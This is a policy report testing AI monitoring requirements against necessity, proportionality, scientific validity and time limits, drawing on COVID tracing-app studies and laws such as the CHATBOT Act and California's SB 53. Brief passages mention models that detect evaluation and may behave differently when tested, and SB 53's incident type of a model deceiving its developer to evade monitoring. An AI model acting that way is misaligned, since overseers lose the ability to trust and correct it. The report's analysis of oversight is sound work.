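# Scientific validity, necessity, time limits and proportionality as a test for monitoring deployed AI systems

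## The four principles and what it means to monitor an AI system

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments in dozens of countries released contact-tracing apps, which told people if they had been near someone with the virus. The apps could help slow the epidemic, but they worked by recording who had been close to whom. In *Ethical guidelines for COVID-19 tracing apps*, four digital ethicists at Oxford (Morley, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) argued that such an app is ethical only if it is necessary, proportional, scientifically valid and time-bound.

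AI now raises a similar problem. A law, a court order or a provider's conditions of use can require a company to monitor an AI system already in use, log what passes through it, or keep those logs for months. This report calls this kind of duty a monitoring requirement. Such a requirement may catch faults and misuse that nobody found before release, but it may also create a lasting record of what people typed. Morley and colleagues wrote about phones in a pandemic, so applying their test to AI monitoring extends their argument beyond the case they considered. Whether the extension works depends on what each principle requires and what monitoring involves.

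### How a contact-tracing app works

In traditional contact tracing, a health worker asks an infected person whom they remember meeting, then finds those people and advises them to isolate. COVID-19 strained this method because people could pass on the virus for days before they felt ill, and few could recall everyone they had been near in that time. Mello and Wang (2020) pointed out in *Ethics and Governance for Digital Disease Surveillance* that there were also far too few health workers to do the interviews.

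An app keeps the record automatically. Singapore's TraceTogether, one of the earliest, used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in most phones. When two users came within about six feet of each other, their phones exchanged identifier numbers and stored them. If one user later tested positive, the stored numbers showed which phones had been nearby, and their owners could receive a warning.

Designers had to choose where the matching would take place. In a centralized system, such as those of Singapore and Australia, the phone sends its data to a database run by a body such as the national health agency, whose computers work out who met whom. The data are pseudonymized, with a code replacing each name. In a decentralized system, each phone does the matching itself, and most of the data never leave it. The choice affects how much power the authorities gain. *Analyzing the Human Rights Impact of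 Increased Digital Public Health Surveillance* (Sekalala, Dagron and colleagues, 2020) explained that the centralized model lets the state learn of each contact and enforce a quarantine, whereas a decentralized app gives users more say over what the authorities see. Germany switched to the decentralized design after some 300 experts signed an open letter against its first plan. Italy also switched, after Apple and Google announced that they would support decentralized apps.

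Both designs depend on a rough measurement. Bluetooth detects that two phones are close, which is only a proxy for infection risk. If a wall stands between their owners, an alert is a false positive.

### The test and its sixteen questions

Morley and colleagues accepted that a government may restrict some rights for a time to end a pandemic, as it does when it quarantines people, and they thought it arguably unethical not to use a tracing app when one is necessary. They objected to the attitude that anything is worth trying in a crisis. A bad app can do lasting harm to rights and use up money that could have gone elsewhere, and a government that deploys one can lose the trust it needs for a second attempt.

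The four principles are abstract, and an app can meet them in many ways, so they were turned into a checklist of 16 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. The first four questions are about whether this is the right app to develop.

| Principle | Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Is it necessary? | The app must exist to save lives | Better solutions exist |
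| Proportionality | Is it proportionate? | The situation is grave enough to justify the possible harm | The possible harm is out of proportion to the situation |
| Scientific validity | Is it "sufficiently effective, timely, popular and accurate"? | Evidence shows that it will work, come in time, attract enough users and give accurate data | It works badly, comes too early or too late, has few users or is likely to produce false alarms and missed cases |
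| Time limit | Is it temporary? | It has an explicit and reasonable end date | It has no defined end date |

The wording of the principles differs from what their names suggest. For example, an app based on good epidemiology can still fail on scientific validity because it arrives late or too few people install it. More than a month after launch, Australia's COVIDSafe app had not reached its minimum threshold of 40% adoption, and Morley and colleagues judged that this was making it irrelevant to the country's epidemic.

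The two answers on necessity can both apply, since an app might save lives while a better solution also exists. Under a stricter definition that avoids this overlap, a measure is necessary when no existing or less intrusive alternative would achieve the same purpose about as well. The question on proportionality is whether the gravity of the situation justifies the possible harm, so a grave situation could seem to excuse a useless app. The harm should instead be weighed against the benefit expected from the measure itself.

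The checklist partly closes this gap by making necessity depend on scientific validity. "If an app fails, it becomes unnecessary, and thus unethical," Morley and colleagues wrote. A tool that does not achieve its purpose cannot be necessary for that purpose, however serious the emergency. Likewise, anyone who defends an AI monitoring requirement by pointing to a danger still has to show that the monitoring reduces that danger.

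The other twelve questions are about whether the developers are building the app the right way. Four concern the user's control: whether use is voluntary, whether people consent to each sharing of data, whether the data stay private and anonymous, and whether users can erase them. Four more concern purpose: whether the app has a defined aim, whether it keeps to that aim, whether it serves only prevention, and whether it is kept from being used to punish people who disobey the rules. The remaining four are whether the code is open to inspection, whether everyone can get the app, whether everyone can operate it, and whether there is a process for shutting it down.

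This division leaves repurposing, the use of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, outside the four principles. A measure could in theory pass all four while its records reached the police or an advertiser. Morley, Cowls and colleagues (2020) had seen this problem in an earlier version of their argument. *Ethical Guidelines for SARS-CoV-2 Digital Tracking and Tracing Systems* sets out the four principles, calls them "insufficient", and adds twelve "enabling factors" for that reason. Failing one principle is therefore a reason to reject a measure, but passing all four leaves questions about its design open.

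In theory an ethical app satisfies all 16 conditions, but the authors expected trade-offs in practice that vary by place and time. An app that runs only on certain phones is easier to justify in South Korea, where more than 95% of people owned a smartphone in 2018, than in Japan, where 66% did. In *Contact-tracing apps*, Braun and Hummel (2020) objected that the answers also depend on the assessor's starting values.

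Because the answers change, Morley and colleagues wanted an independent body, such as a regulator or an ethics board, to ask the questions again at regular intervals. They ruled out the designers and the government for this role. A review and exit strategy should specify in advance when an app that no longer helps must be improved or withdrawn, and how fast.

### Where the principles come from

Morley and colleagues derived their principles from three human rights texts. One is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty whose Article 17 protects people against arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence. In *General Comment No. 16* (1988), the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, interprets Article 17 as requiring states to guarantee this protection against interference by private persons and companies as well as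 by public authorities. This interpretation is useful for AI because companies usually hold the logs.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is narrower in one respect, since its limits on interference apply to public authorities. An authority may interfere with private life or correspondence only if it acts in accordance with the law and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the listed aims, which include public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health.

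The third text, the Siracusa Principles, explains what such conditions require when a state limits rights under the Covenant. It came out of a meeting of 31 experts in international law in Siracusa, Italy, in the spring of 1984. The American Association for the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), a lawyers' human rights organization, called the meeting because governments were declaring martial law or states of emergency on thin pretexts to suppress rights, according to the introduction to the ICJ's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984). The Netherlands forwarded the principles to the UN that August. They do not bind states, but Sekalala and colleagues describe them as central to how the field of health and human rights understands limits on rights in an emergency.

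One half of the UN Economic and Social Council's version of the text (1985) covers ordinary limits on rights. A limit counts as necessary only if it rests on a ground that the treaty recognizes, responds to "a pressing public or social need", pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. The state must use no more restrictive means than the purpose requires, may not apply the limit for any other purpose, and carries the burden of justifying it. People must be able to challenge abuse of the limit. A limit based on public health must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick and injured.

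The other half sets stricter conditions for derogation, the suspension of certain rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The severity, duration and geographic scope of each measure must be strictly necessary to deal with the threat. The danger must be actual, clear, present or imminent, and "an apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. The state must end the derogation in the shortest time possible, and national law must provide for prompt and periodic independent review by the legislature.

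The Siracusa Principles explicitly require necessity and proportionality, but not scientific validity. The closest they come is requiring that any assessment of necessity rest on "objective considerations". Later writers developed the implication. Sekalala and colleagues, for instance, held that necessity itself requires scientific validity and accuracy, and that proportionality requires measures to be time-bound and limited to their purpose. Their two headings therefore cover nearly the same demands as the four-principle test. The time limit has a clear source in the half of the Siracusa Principles on emergencies, but none of the paragraphs on ordinary limits sets a maximum duration. The case for a time limit on a permanent monitoring law that is not based on an emergency therefore has to rest on other grounds.

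Two other frameworks from 2020 drew on the same tradition. In *Digital tools against COVID-19*, Gasser, Ienca and colleagues (2020) considered symptom checkers, quarantine enforcement and models of population movement as well as contact tracing. They listed scientific validity, repurposing and expiration among the ethical issues, and gave policymakers ten steps to work through but no threshold for deciding whether a tool passes. They also noted that uncertainty about whether a tool works makes its proportionality harder to judge.

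Mello and Wang relied on two principles. The first was to compare a technology with what would happen without it, which in 2020 meant orders confining whole populations to their homes. The second was that the technology must be the least burdensome way to reach the public health goal. These principles resemble necessity and proportionality, but Mello and Wang's advice on enrolment and data collection differed from that of Morley and colleagues. Morley and colleagues gave the better rating to an app that people choose to install and that keeps data on the phone. Mello and Wang preferred to enrol people by default and let them opt out, because voluntary uptake looked too low to stop the virus. They also wanted health officials to receive identifiable data under strict limits.

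### What monitoring an AI system means

Writers on health surveillance have also applied these ideas to AI, but mostly to AI as a tool for surveillance. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people*, for example, is about when health agencies may use AI to watch a population for signs of disease. By contrast, someone monitoring a deployed AI system wants to learn about the system itself, and observes people in the process because they use it.

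The most thorough recent account of AI monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops held in 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and on the center's review of 87 papers. The report defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. A system counts as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", so a trial on a single hospital ward qualifies. The definition covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not broader trends such as how many firms have adopted AI.

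The definition is wide enough to include both timing a system's responses and having a person read every conversation. Two narrower terms help distinguish such cases. Logging is the automatic recording of events or content while a system runs, and retention is keeping that material afterwards. Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot. Counting the questions it fails to answer each day is monitoring, storing every question and answer is logging, and keeping them for ninety days is retention. The pharmacy could also check each conversation as it happens without storing any, or store them all without ever looking at them. These arrangements expose customers to different risks, and a rule that only requires "monitoring" does not specify which one the pharmacy must adopt.

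Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories according to what the observer wants to know. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What the observer wants to know | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A shop puts the same questions about refunds to its chatbot every month and compares the answers |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Engineers at a translation service track delays and outages |
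| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and gives them good-quality results | A school checks whether a homework tutor agrees with pupils who are wrong |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | A bank looks for attempts to trick its assistant into revealing another customer's balance |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | An employer checks a tool that ranks job applicants against discrimination law |
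| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | A company studies whether heavy users of its companion chatbot become lonelier |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and they require very different amounts of personal information. An engineer can measure an outage without seeing what anyone wrote, and the shop can test its chatbot with its own questions. But the bank can hardly recognize an attempted deception without examining what customers typed.

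Developers now commonly test their models before release, but Rao and colleagues argue that monitoring is still needed afterwards because most of those tests take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a good result in testing does not guarantee a good result later. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in testing than in use. Problems discovered only after release include invented facts, flattery of users and security holes. Rao and colleagues see monitoring as a way to confirm that a system works reliably in the real world, track unforeseen outputs and find unexpected effects when people use the system in a new setting. The findings can then improve both the system and the tests run before the next release.

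These are good reasons for monitoring in general, but they do not by themselves justify any particular requirement. Rao and colleagues call measurement after release "necessary" because testing before release leaves things undiscovered. The necessity principle in the four-principle test instead compares ways of discovering them. For example, a developer may well need to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. If a small sample of conversations with the names removed is enough to find out, a rule that made the developer keep every conversation would fail the test.

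Rao and colleagues list possible harm to privacy and security among the barriers to monitoring, along with a shortage of trusted methods. Logs of a system's activity may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. One workshop participant asked whether reviewers could use system logs to check reliability, and how they could protect privacy while doing so. Removing names does not always prevent identification, because an outsider can sometimes work out who the user was from the timestamps and details in an incident report.

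## Who is being watched, and what a monitoring requirement can demand

The four principles come from texts about human rights, so they apply to monitoring only where it affects a person. Whether monitoring intrudes on anyone depends on whom the information is about, and the six categories that Rao and colleagues use are not enough to determine this.

### System, operator and user

An observer may want information about the AI system, the operator that runs it, or its users. Information about the system includes its error rate and its uptime (the share of time it is available). Information about the operator shows whether it obeys the law and how it handles incidents. Information about users includes their prompts, files and conversations.

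The operator is usually a company, which may object to monitoring because of its cost or the risk to trade secrets. These objections can be serious, but Morley and colleagues designed their test to protect people whose contacts are recorded. A company's compliance file raises that concern only if it identifies someone, such as an employee who made a mistake or a customer who complained.

The distinction is easy to apply to a simple fault log. Suppose a hospital's scheduling assistant records the time, the server and an error code each time it fails. If these lines reveal nothing about patients, requiring the hospital to keep them for ten years would not intrude on anyone, though it might waste money. The same requirement could intrude on patients if the software also saves the request that caused the failure, because the request may mention a chemotherapy appointment. Developers have a good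 reason to save the request, since it helps them reproduce the fault. Someone therefore has to check what a fault log contains before deciding whether keeping it would intrude on patients.

Logs are harder to assess when they come from AI agents, which carry out tasks by opening files, running commands and sending messages. Suppose a software company asks an agent to find out why a customer's invoice is wrong. The agent reads the billing program's code, then an email in which the customer explains that she fell behind on payments after a divorce. A complete log contains both the code, which is confidential business material, and the email, which is private correspondence of the kind Article 17 of the Covenant protects. The customer never used the agent and may not know it exists, so the company's acceptance of the provider's terms cannot replace her consent. For the test, "users" must therefore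 include anyone whose information reaches the system through somebody else. A log that listed the agent's actions without the contents of the files would intrude less, although file names and subject lines can also reveal a lot.

A third case is a record of children's chats that a company keeps for their parents. The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Cruz and three other senators introduced in April, would make chatbot companies require a family account for any user they know to be under 13. For users aged 13 to 17, a company would need a parent's consent and have to offer the parent the same kind of account. The account would give parents "a full record of the conversations and activity" of the child and tools to analyze it at scale. Parents could also limit how long the chatbot drew on a child's earlier messages when composing replies, but this limit would not apply to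 the parents' record, which could last longer.

The bill's sponsors want to protect children from chatbots, but the record includes what the child wrote as well as what the chatbot answered. Reading it therefore means monitoring the child as well as the system, so the four principles apply in full. Parents have an authority over their children that companies and governments lack, which may justify more access to an eight-year-old's chats than to a stranger's. That justification is weaker when a 17-year-old has asked the chatbot about violence at home.

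Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, argued on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the bill would create a permanent, centralized archive of teenagers' conversations, which hackers and civil litigants would want and someone could get into during a family dispute. The text as introduced does not require a permanent record, but it sets no date for deletion. Mullin's claim that the bill addressed none of these risks is a little too strong, because one clause forbids companies to reuse personal data that they voluntarily collect in order to comply, or to keep it longer than compliance requires. But that clause is in a section about determining a user's age, and it may not cover conversations that another section requires companies to show parents.

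### Recording, retaining, searching and reporting

Monitoring requirements also differ in what they make the operator do. A duty to record requires logging, and a duty to retain requires keeping the logs. A duty to search requires the operator to look through material for something specific, such as instructions for building a weapon. A duty to report requires it to tell someone else, usually a public authority, what it has found.

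A law can impose any of these without the others. A regulator might require a pharmacy only to report cases in which its chatbot's advice harmed a customer. The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to record by requiring that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically.

The duties in a bill can also grow as it moves through a legislature. In August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee sent an amended CHATBOT Act to the full Senate with unanimous support, according to its *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Cruz's prepared remarks, in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, described duties to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and to notify the parents if the minor has a family account. A company must notice a danger before it can notify parents, so in practice the notification duty would push companies to search conversations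 as well as store them. On the same day, the committee advanced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which addresses how long a chatbot may retain and use its memory of a minor's chats.

### Why US courts separate reporting from searching

In the United States, the difference between searching and reporting matters under the Constitution. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains the difference through the law on child sexual abuse material. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, requires electronic service providers to report any such material they detect to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but does not require them to look for it.

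Defendants have argued that this arrangement violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. The amendment does not apply to a search that a private company makes for its own reasons, but it can apply if the government encourages or takes part in the search so much that the company is in effect acting for it. Federal appeals courts have rejected the challenges because the statute requires only reporting and expressly disclaims any duty to monitor. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since providers remain free not to search their users' data.

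By this reasoning, Congress could probably require a chatbot company to report a planned attack it came across. A law ordering the company to scan every conversation for such plans would raise the constitutional question that the reporting statute avoids.

Courts use the distinction between voluntary and required scanning to decide whether the government is responsible for a search, but it makes little difference to the user, because the company examines the same words either way. The UN Human Rights Committee reads Article 17 as covering companies too, which is a reason to apply the four principles to voluntary scanning. A measure could therefore survive a Fourth Amendment challenge and still fail the four-principle test.

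### The bank-records precedent

The closest American precedent for a duty to record comes from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above certain thresholds, to help the police detect money laundering. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, the court was persuaded because the government needed legal process to obtain the records, the rules covered specific categories of transaction, and the records were clearly connected to legitimate law enforcement.

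These three features resemble parts of the four-principle test, though none of them is a time limit. Confining the rules to certain transactions makes them less intrusive, which bears on necessity and proportionality. The connection with law enforcement is a weak form of scientific validity, because it shows that the records are relevant to the purpose but not how many crimes they help to solve.

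The precedent may not extend to conversations with a chatbot, which can reveal far more about a person than a list of payments. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a third party such as a bank. Later decisions have weakened that rule for digital data. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit gave emails held by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location. It considered how revealing the data are, how much they cover, and whether their collection is "inescapable and automatic".

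de Mello Barreto thought the last factor was the weakest for AI, because people consciously type their questions. Agents strengthen it. When an agent reads through a mailbox, the log fills with material that nobody typed into a prompt, including messages from people who never chose to deal with an AI company.

If courts applied *Carpenter* to AI, they might strike down blanket record-keeping but uphold narrower duties. De Mello Barreto speculated that under a narrower regime, automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon, and companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. Companies would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police could not use the data for lesser offenses, and independent boards would check that the program did not expand. Applying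 the checklist of Morley and colleagues would lead to much the same limits.

### The incentive not to look

If a company must report what it finds but does not have to search, it can avoid the duty by finding less. de Mello Barreto compared Facebook with WhatsApp. Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook pages, but it cannot detect such material on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages by default. AI companies could similarly limit what they find by running models on users' devices. Some are also working on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

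The comparison shows that a company can put material out of its own reach, but not that a reporting duty was the reason. Encryption also protects users from criminals and from the company itself, and many people want it for that purpose. Meta looks for abuse material on Facebook although the statute does not require it to, which is evidence against the objection. AI providers also have their own reasons to look for misuse, including keeping attackers off their services. The objection is strongest where looking is expensive and the company gains little from what it learns.

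A legislature that wants to remove the incentive can add a duty to search, but that would bring back the intrusion and the constitutional difficulty. It could also require operators to search material that does not come from users, for example by regularly testing their own systems.

### Incident reporting under California's SB 53

Recent American laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, rely mainly on reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24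 hours.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage;
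- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items requires the developer to hand over prompts or name a user, so the duty mainly concerns the system and its operator. The act's retention duty applies to the developer's own documents. A large developer that redacts part of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years.

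A report could still contain personal information. For example, if a user had obtained help with a weapon, a description of the incident might identify that person. The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law, but the state may share them with the legislature, the federal government and other agencies. Officials must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, a list that does not include users' privacy. The annual summaries that the state must produce from January 2027 protect users better because they may contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

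SB 53 imposes a partial duty to search. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. They choose the method, so one company might read samples of conversations while another relies on tests of the model. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but need no such framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance and leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Since the reporting deadlines run from discovery, they may never begin for a developer that looks carelessly. The law does give some reasons to look and to speak up, since it protects employees who report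 safety risks and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

The definition of an incident also leaves out a good deal. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the act did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, an omission that state senator Scott Wiener considered a mistake. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception of the developer, so an AI system could break into a company's computers without triggering a report. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself wanted California to amend the framework "to expand safeguards". In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory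 safety standards and oversight.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Californian approach as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. That is a reasonable purpose for incident reports, and the state can judge the reports by how well they serve it. If they miss most serious incidents, they will be poor evidence for future legislation.

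### Statutes, court orders and terms of use

A company may have to monitor because of a statute, a court order or another company's conditions of use, and the source affects who should justify the requirement. A statute applies to a whole class of operators, usually after public debate, and stays in force until the legislature changes it. The legislature should therefore be able to show that the statute meets the four principles.

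A court order normally binds particular parties in one dispute. A judge may, for instance, tell a chatbot provider to stop deleting conversations that could serve as evidence in a lawsuit. The order has a narrower purpose than a statute, but it can affect millions of users who have no part in the case. The judge is then best placed to ask whether a sample would be enough and when deletion can resume.

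Providers also set their own requirements. A provider may scan conversations for misuse or retain prompts as a condition of using its model. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a federal law, restricts companies' access to users' communications, with exceptions for consent, ordinary business, protection of the provider's property and emergencies. de Mello Barreto noted that technology companies usually seek consent through their privacy policies, and that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. The emergency exception lets a provider warn the police of an immediate danger to life but does not clearly require it to.

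Consent through terms of use only loosely resembles the voluntary use that Morley and colleagues wanted for tracing apps. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's terms can choose another if a comparable one has better terms. An employee whose firm chose the tool has less freedom, and a customer whose email an agent reads has none. In such cases, the provider should have to meet the same four principles as a legislature, even where the law lets it rely on consent.

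### Which requirements the four principles cover

The table shows how far the four principles apply to each combination of the three objects of monitoring and the four duties. "Fully" means the requirement exposes what identifiable people wrote or did, so it should pass all four principles. "Partly" means the requirement may incidentally collect information about people, and the principles apply to that part. "Not at all" means the requirement does not intrude on anyone, though it may still be useless or too expensive.

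| Object | Record | Retain | Search | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: error rates, uptime | Not at all, if the log has no personal data | Not at all, unless someone could later link the log to a person | Not at all, if the operator uses its own test questions | Not at all, for figures such as hours of downtime |
| Operator: compliance, incidents | Partly, because files may name staff or customers | Partly, for as long as those names remain | Partly, but fully if the operator reads conversations to find incidents | Partly, as under SB 53, where a description might identify a user |
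| Users: prompts, files, conversations, including other people's emails in an agent's log | Fully, as with the chat records in the CHATBOT Act | Fully, even if nobody reads the material | Fully, even if the operator stores nothing | Fully if the report identifies a person, partly if it gives only totals |

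## Scientific validity: does the monitoring work?

A monitoring requirement that exposes what people wrote has to produce some benefit in return. Success depends on four steps: the tool detects the right thing, it does so early enough, someone acts on the signal, and the action reduces harm. Good results at one step cannot make up for failure at another, just as a smoke alarm that detects every fire does not help if no one can hear it.

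Detection is usually the easiest step to measure, and much of the evidence about monitoring tools covers only that step. Researchers also studied later steps for two national contact-tracing apps and found very different results.

### The NHS app in England and Wales

England and Wales launched the NHS COVID-19 app on September 24, 2020, using the decentralized system from Apple and Google. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app's first three months. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent roughly 1.7 million notifications telling people to quarantine.

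About 6% of the people who received a notification later reported a positive test. The rate for human contact tracers was similar, with 6.9% of the close contacts they traced that winter becoming cases. The 6% is probably an underestimate, since some infected people never took a test or never entered the result. Whether the other notifications were false positives depends on what the app was supposed to detect. Most of them did not correspond to an infection, but they could still have correctly detected exposure, because many people who meet an infected person do not catch the virus. AI monitors raise the same difficulty. An alert for "talk of suicide" may describe a conversation correctly without showing that the user is at risk, for example when the user is a nurse preparing a lecture.

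*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reported that the app's warnings usually arrived within four hours, although the infected user first had to wait for a test result. Much less is known about what people did after being warned. In one set of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while in later surveys the figure was above 80%. Wymant and colleagues chose a value in between, assuming that quarantine prevented 61% of transmissions.

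They then used two methods to estimate how many cases the app had averted. A model that combined the notifications, the infection rate, the timing and the assumed effect of quarantine gave 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000). A statistical comparison of local areas gave 594,000 (range 317,000 to 914,000). About 1.9 million cases occurred in the same period.

Areas with many app users tended to be richer and more rural, and might have had fewer cases anyway, so Wymant and colleagues compared only neighboring areas with similar case rates before the launch. As a check, they looked at case numbers from before the app existed, which it cannot have affected. Across the whole country, these numbers were different in areas that later took up the app. This link disappeared within the matched groups, which suggests that the matching removed at least part of the hidden difference between areas.

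Neither estimate is conclusive. The comparison overstates the app's effect if some differences between areas remained, and the model understates it if users kept their distance from others because they knew the app was running. Wymant and colleagues thought the true number most likely lay between the two estimates.

An app update in late October 2020 happened to provide further evidence. It changed the app's settings, and each infected user then triggered 2.9 times as many notifications. According to Kendall and colleagues, the estimated effect on cases grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. A model that starts from the number of notifications would produce such a rise almost automatically, but the comparison of areas also found a larger effect after the update. Differences in wealth between areas can hardly explain this, since they did not change in a few weeks. However, lockdown rules did change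 and may have contributed to the larger effect.

For the app's whole first year, Kendall and colleagues estimated that it averted about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths. They multiplied five quantities for each day:

- the number of notifications;
- the share of notified people who were infected;
- the share of their infectious period that fell between the notification and the moment they would have found out in some other way;
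- how much they reduced their risky contacts;
- the number of later cases that each infection would have led to.

With invented but plausible numbers, 1,000 notifications might reach 60 infected people, each with half of their infectious period left. If they cut their risky contacts by 60%, and each would otherwise have started a chain of ten cases, the app prevents 1,000 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 180 cases. If they ignore the warning, the app prevents none, even if the phones measured distance accurately.

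The estimate of 1 million has a wide range, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, because little was known about how people behaved after a warning. Comparing areas could not narrow the range, because by spring 2021 people were traveling more between areas and many were immune. The yearly figure is therefore calculated from assumptions rather than from an observed fall in cases. It also assumes that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the app.

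The app's privacy protections caused part of the uncertainty. Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous, aggregated data, so they could not track whether a person who was warned then quarantined. A design that rates well on privacy in Morley and colleagues' checklist can therefore make scientific validity harder to establish.

### COVIDSafe in New South Wales

When a user of Australia's centralized app tested positive and consented, health staff could see a list of people whose phones had been close by and decide whom to contact. In *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia*, Vogt, Haire and colleagues (2021) compared these lists with the results of ordinary interviews over six months in 2020. The table follows the study's infected people from diagnosis to a useful result.

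| Stage | Infected people |
|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in the study | 619 |
| Used the app while infectious | 137 |
| Staff accessed their app data | 92 |
| The app suggested at least one contact | 32 |
| At least one suggestion was a real close contact | 20 |
| At least one of those contacts was missing from the interviews | 4 |

Of the 205 contacts the app suggested, only 79 (39%) met the definition of a close contact. Some of the others were neighbors on the other side of an apartment wall, or people waiting in separate cars at a drive-through testing site. Vogt and colleagues estimated that the app detected only 15% of the close contacts who were using it. It found 17 people whom the interviews had missed, but all of them finished their quarantine without becoming a case, so the app did not prevent any public exposures.

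Low uptake explains part of this. The app can record a meeting only if both people run it. With 22% uptake and random mixing, it would cover about 5% of meetings (0.22 × 0.22). Staff also had to check every suggested contact by hand, which sometimes delayed calls to real contacts. The staff whom Vogt and colleagues interviewed overwhelmingly thought the app was not useful. An earlier modeling study projected that COVIDSafe would cut cases by 25% if 27% of people downloaded it.

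This design measured detection much more directly than the British studies could, because staff checked the app's suggestions against what they knew of the same cases. But Vogt and colleagues did not know what share of contacts had the app, so they assumed it was 22%, the same as among infected people. When a phone had recorded no contacts, they also could not tell whether its owner had met nobody or the app had failed.

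The results also come from a place with few infections, where interviewers had time to find more than 25,000 close contacts. An app has more to add when interviewers cannot keep up. In England, Kendall and colleagues found that manual tracing reached fewer contacts per case when infections were high, while the app could handle the extra load. The two evaluations covered different apps in different epidemics and used different measures, so they do not prove that decentralized apps work and centralized ones fail.

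A single figure can mislead even more. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers apps in the Western Pacific, describes a small test of Singapore's TraceTogether with 18 hospital doctors. The app correctly ignored 98.4% of the people who were not contacts, which would look excellent on its own, but it detected none of the real contacts.

Summaries of many studies have a similar weakness. *Digital contact tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand* cites a review in which 60% of studies found digital tracing effective "either epidemiologically, technically or with end-users". An app counted as technically effective may only have detected nearby phones. The Norwegian study *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* measured that kind of detection and used the results in a model to estimate the effect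 on the epidemic. The model assumed, among other things, that efforts to isolate people with symptoms were 70% effective and that isolation and quarantine began after four hours. Such a model estimates what an app could achieve if people respond as assumed, but it does not test whether they do.

### Missing standards for AI monitoring

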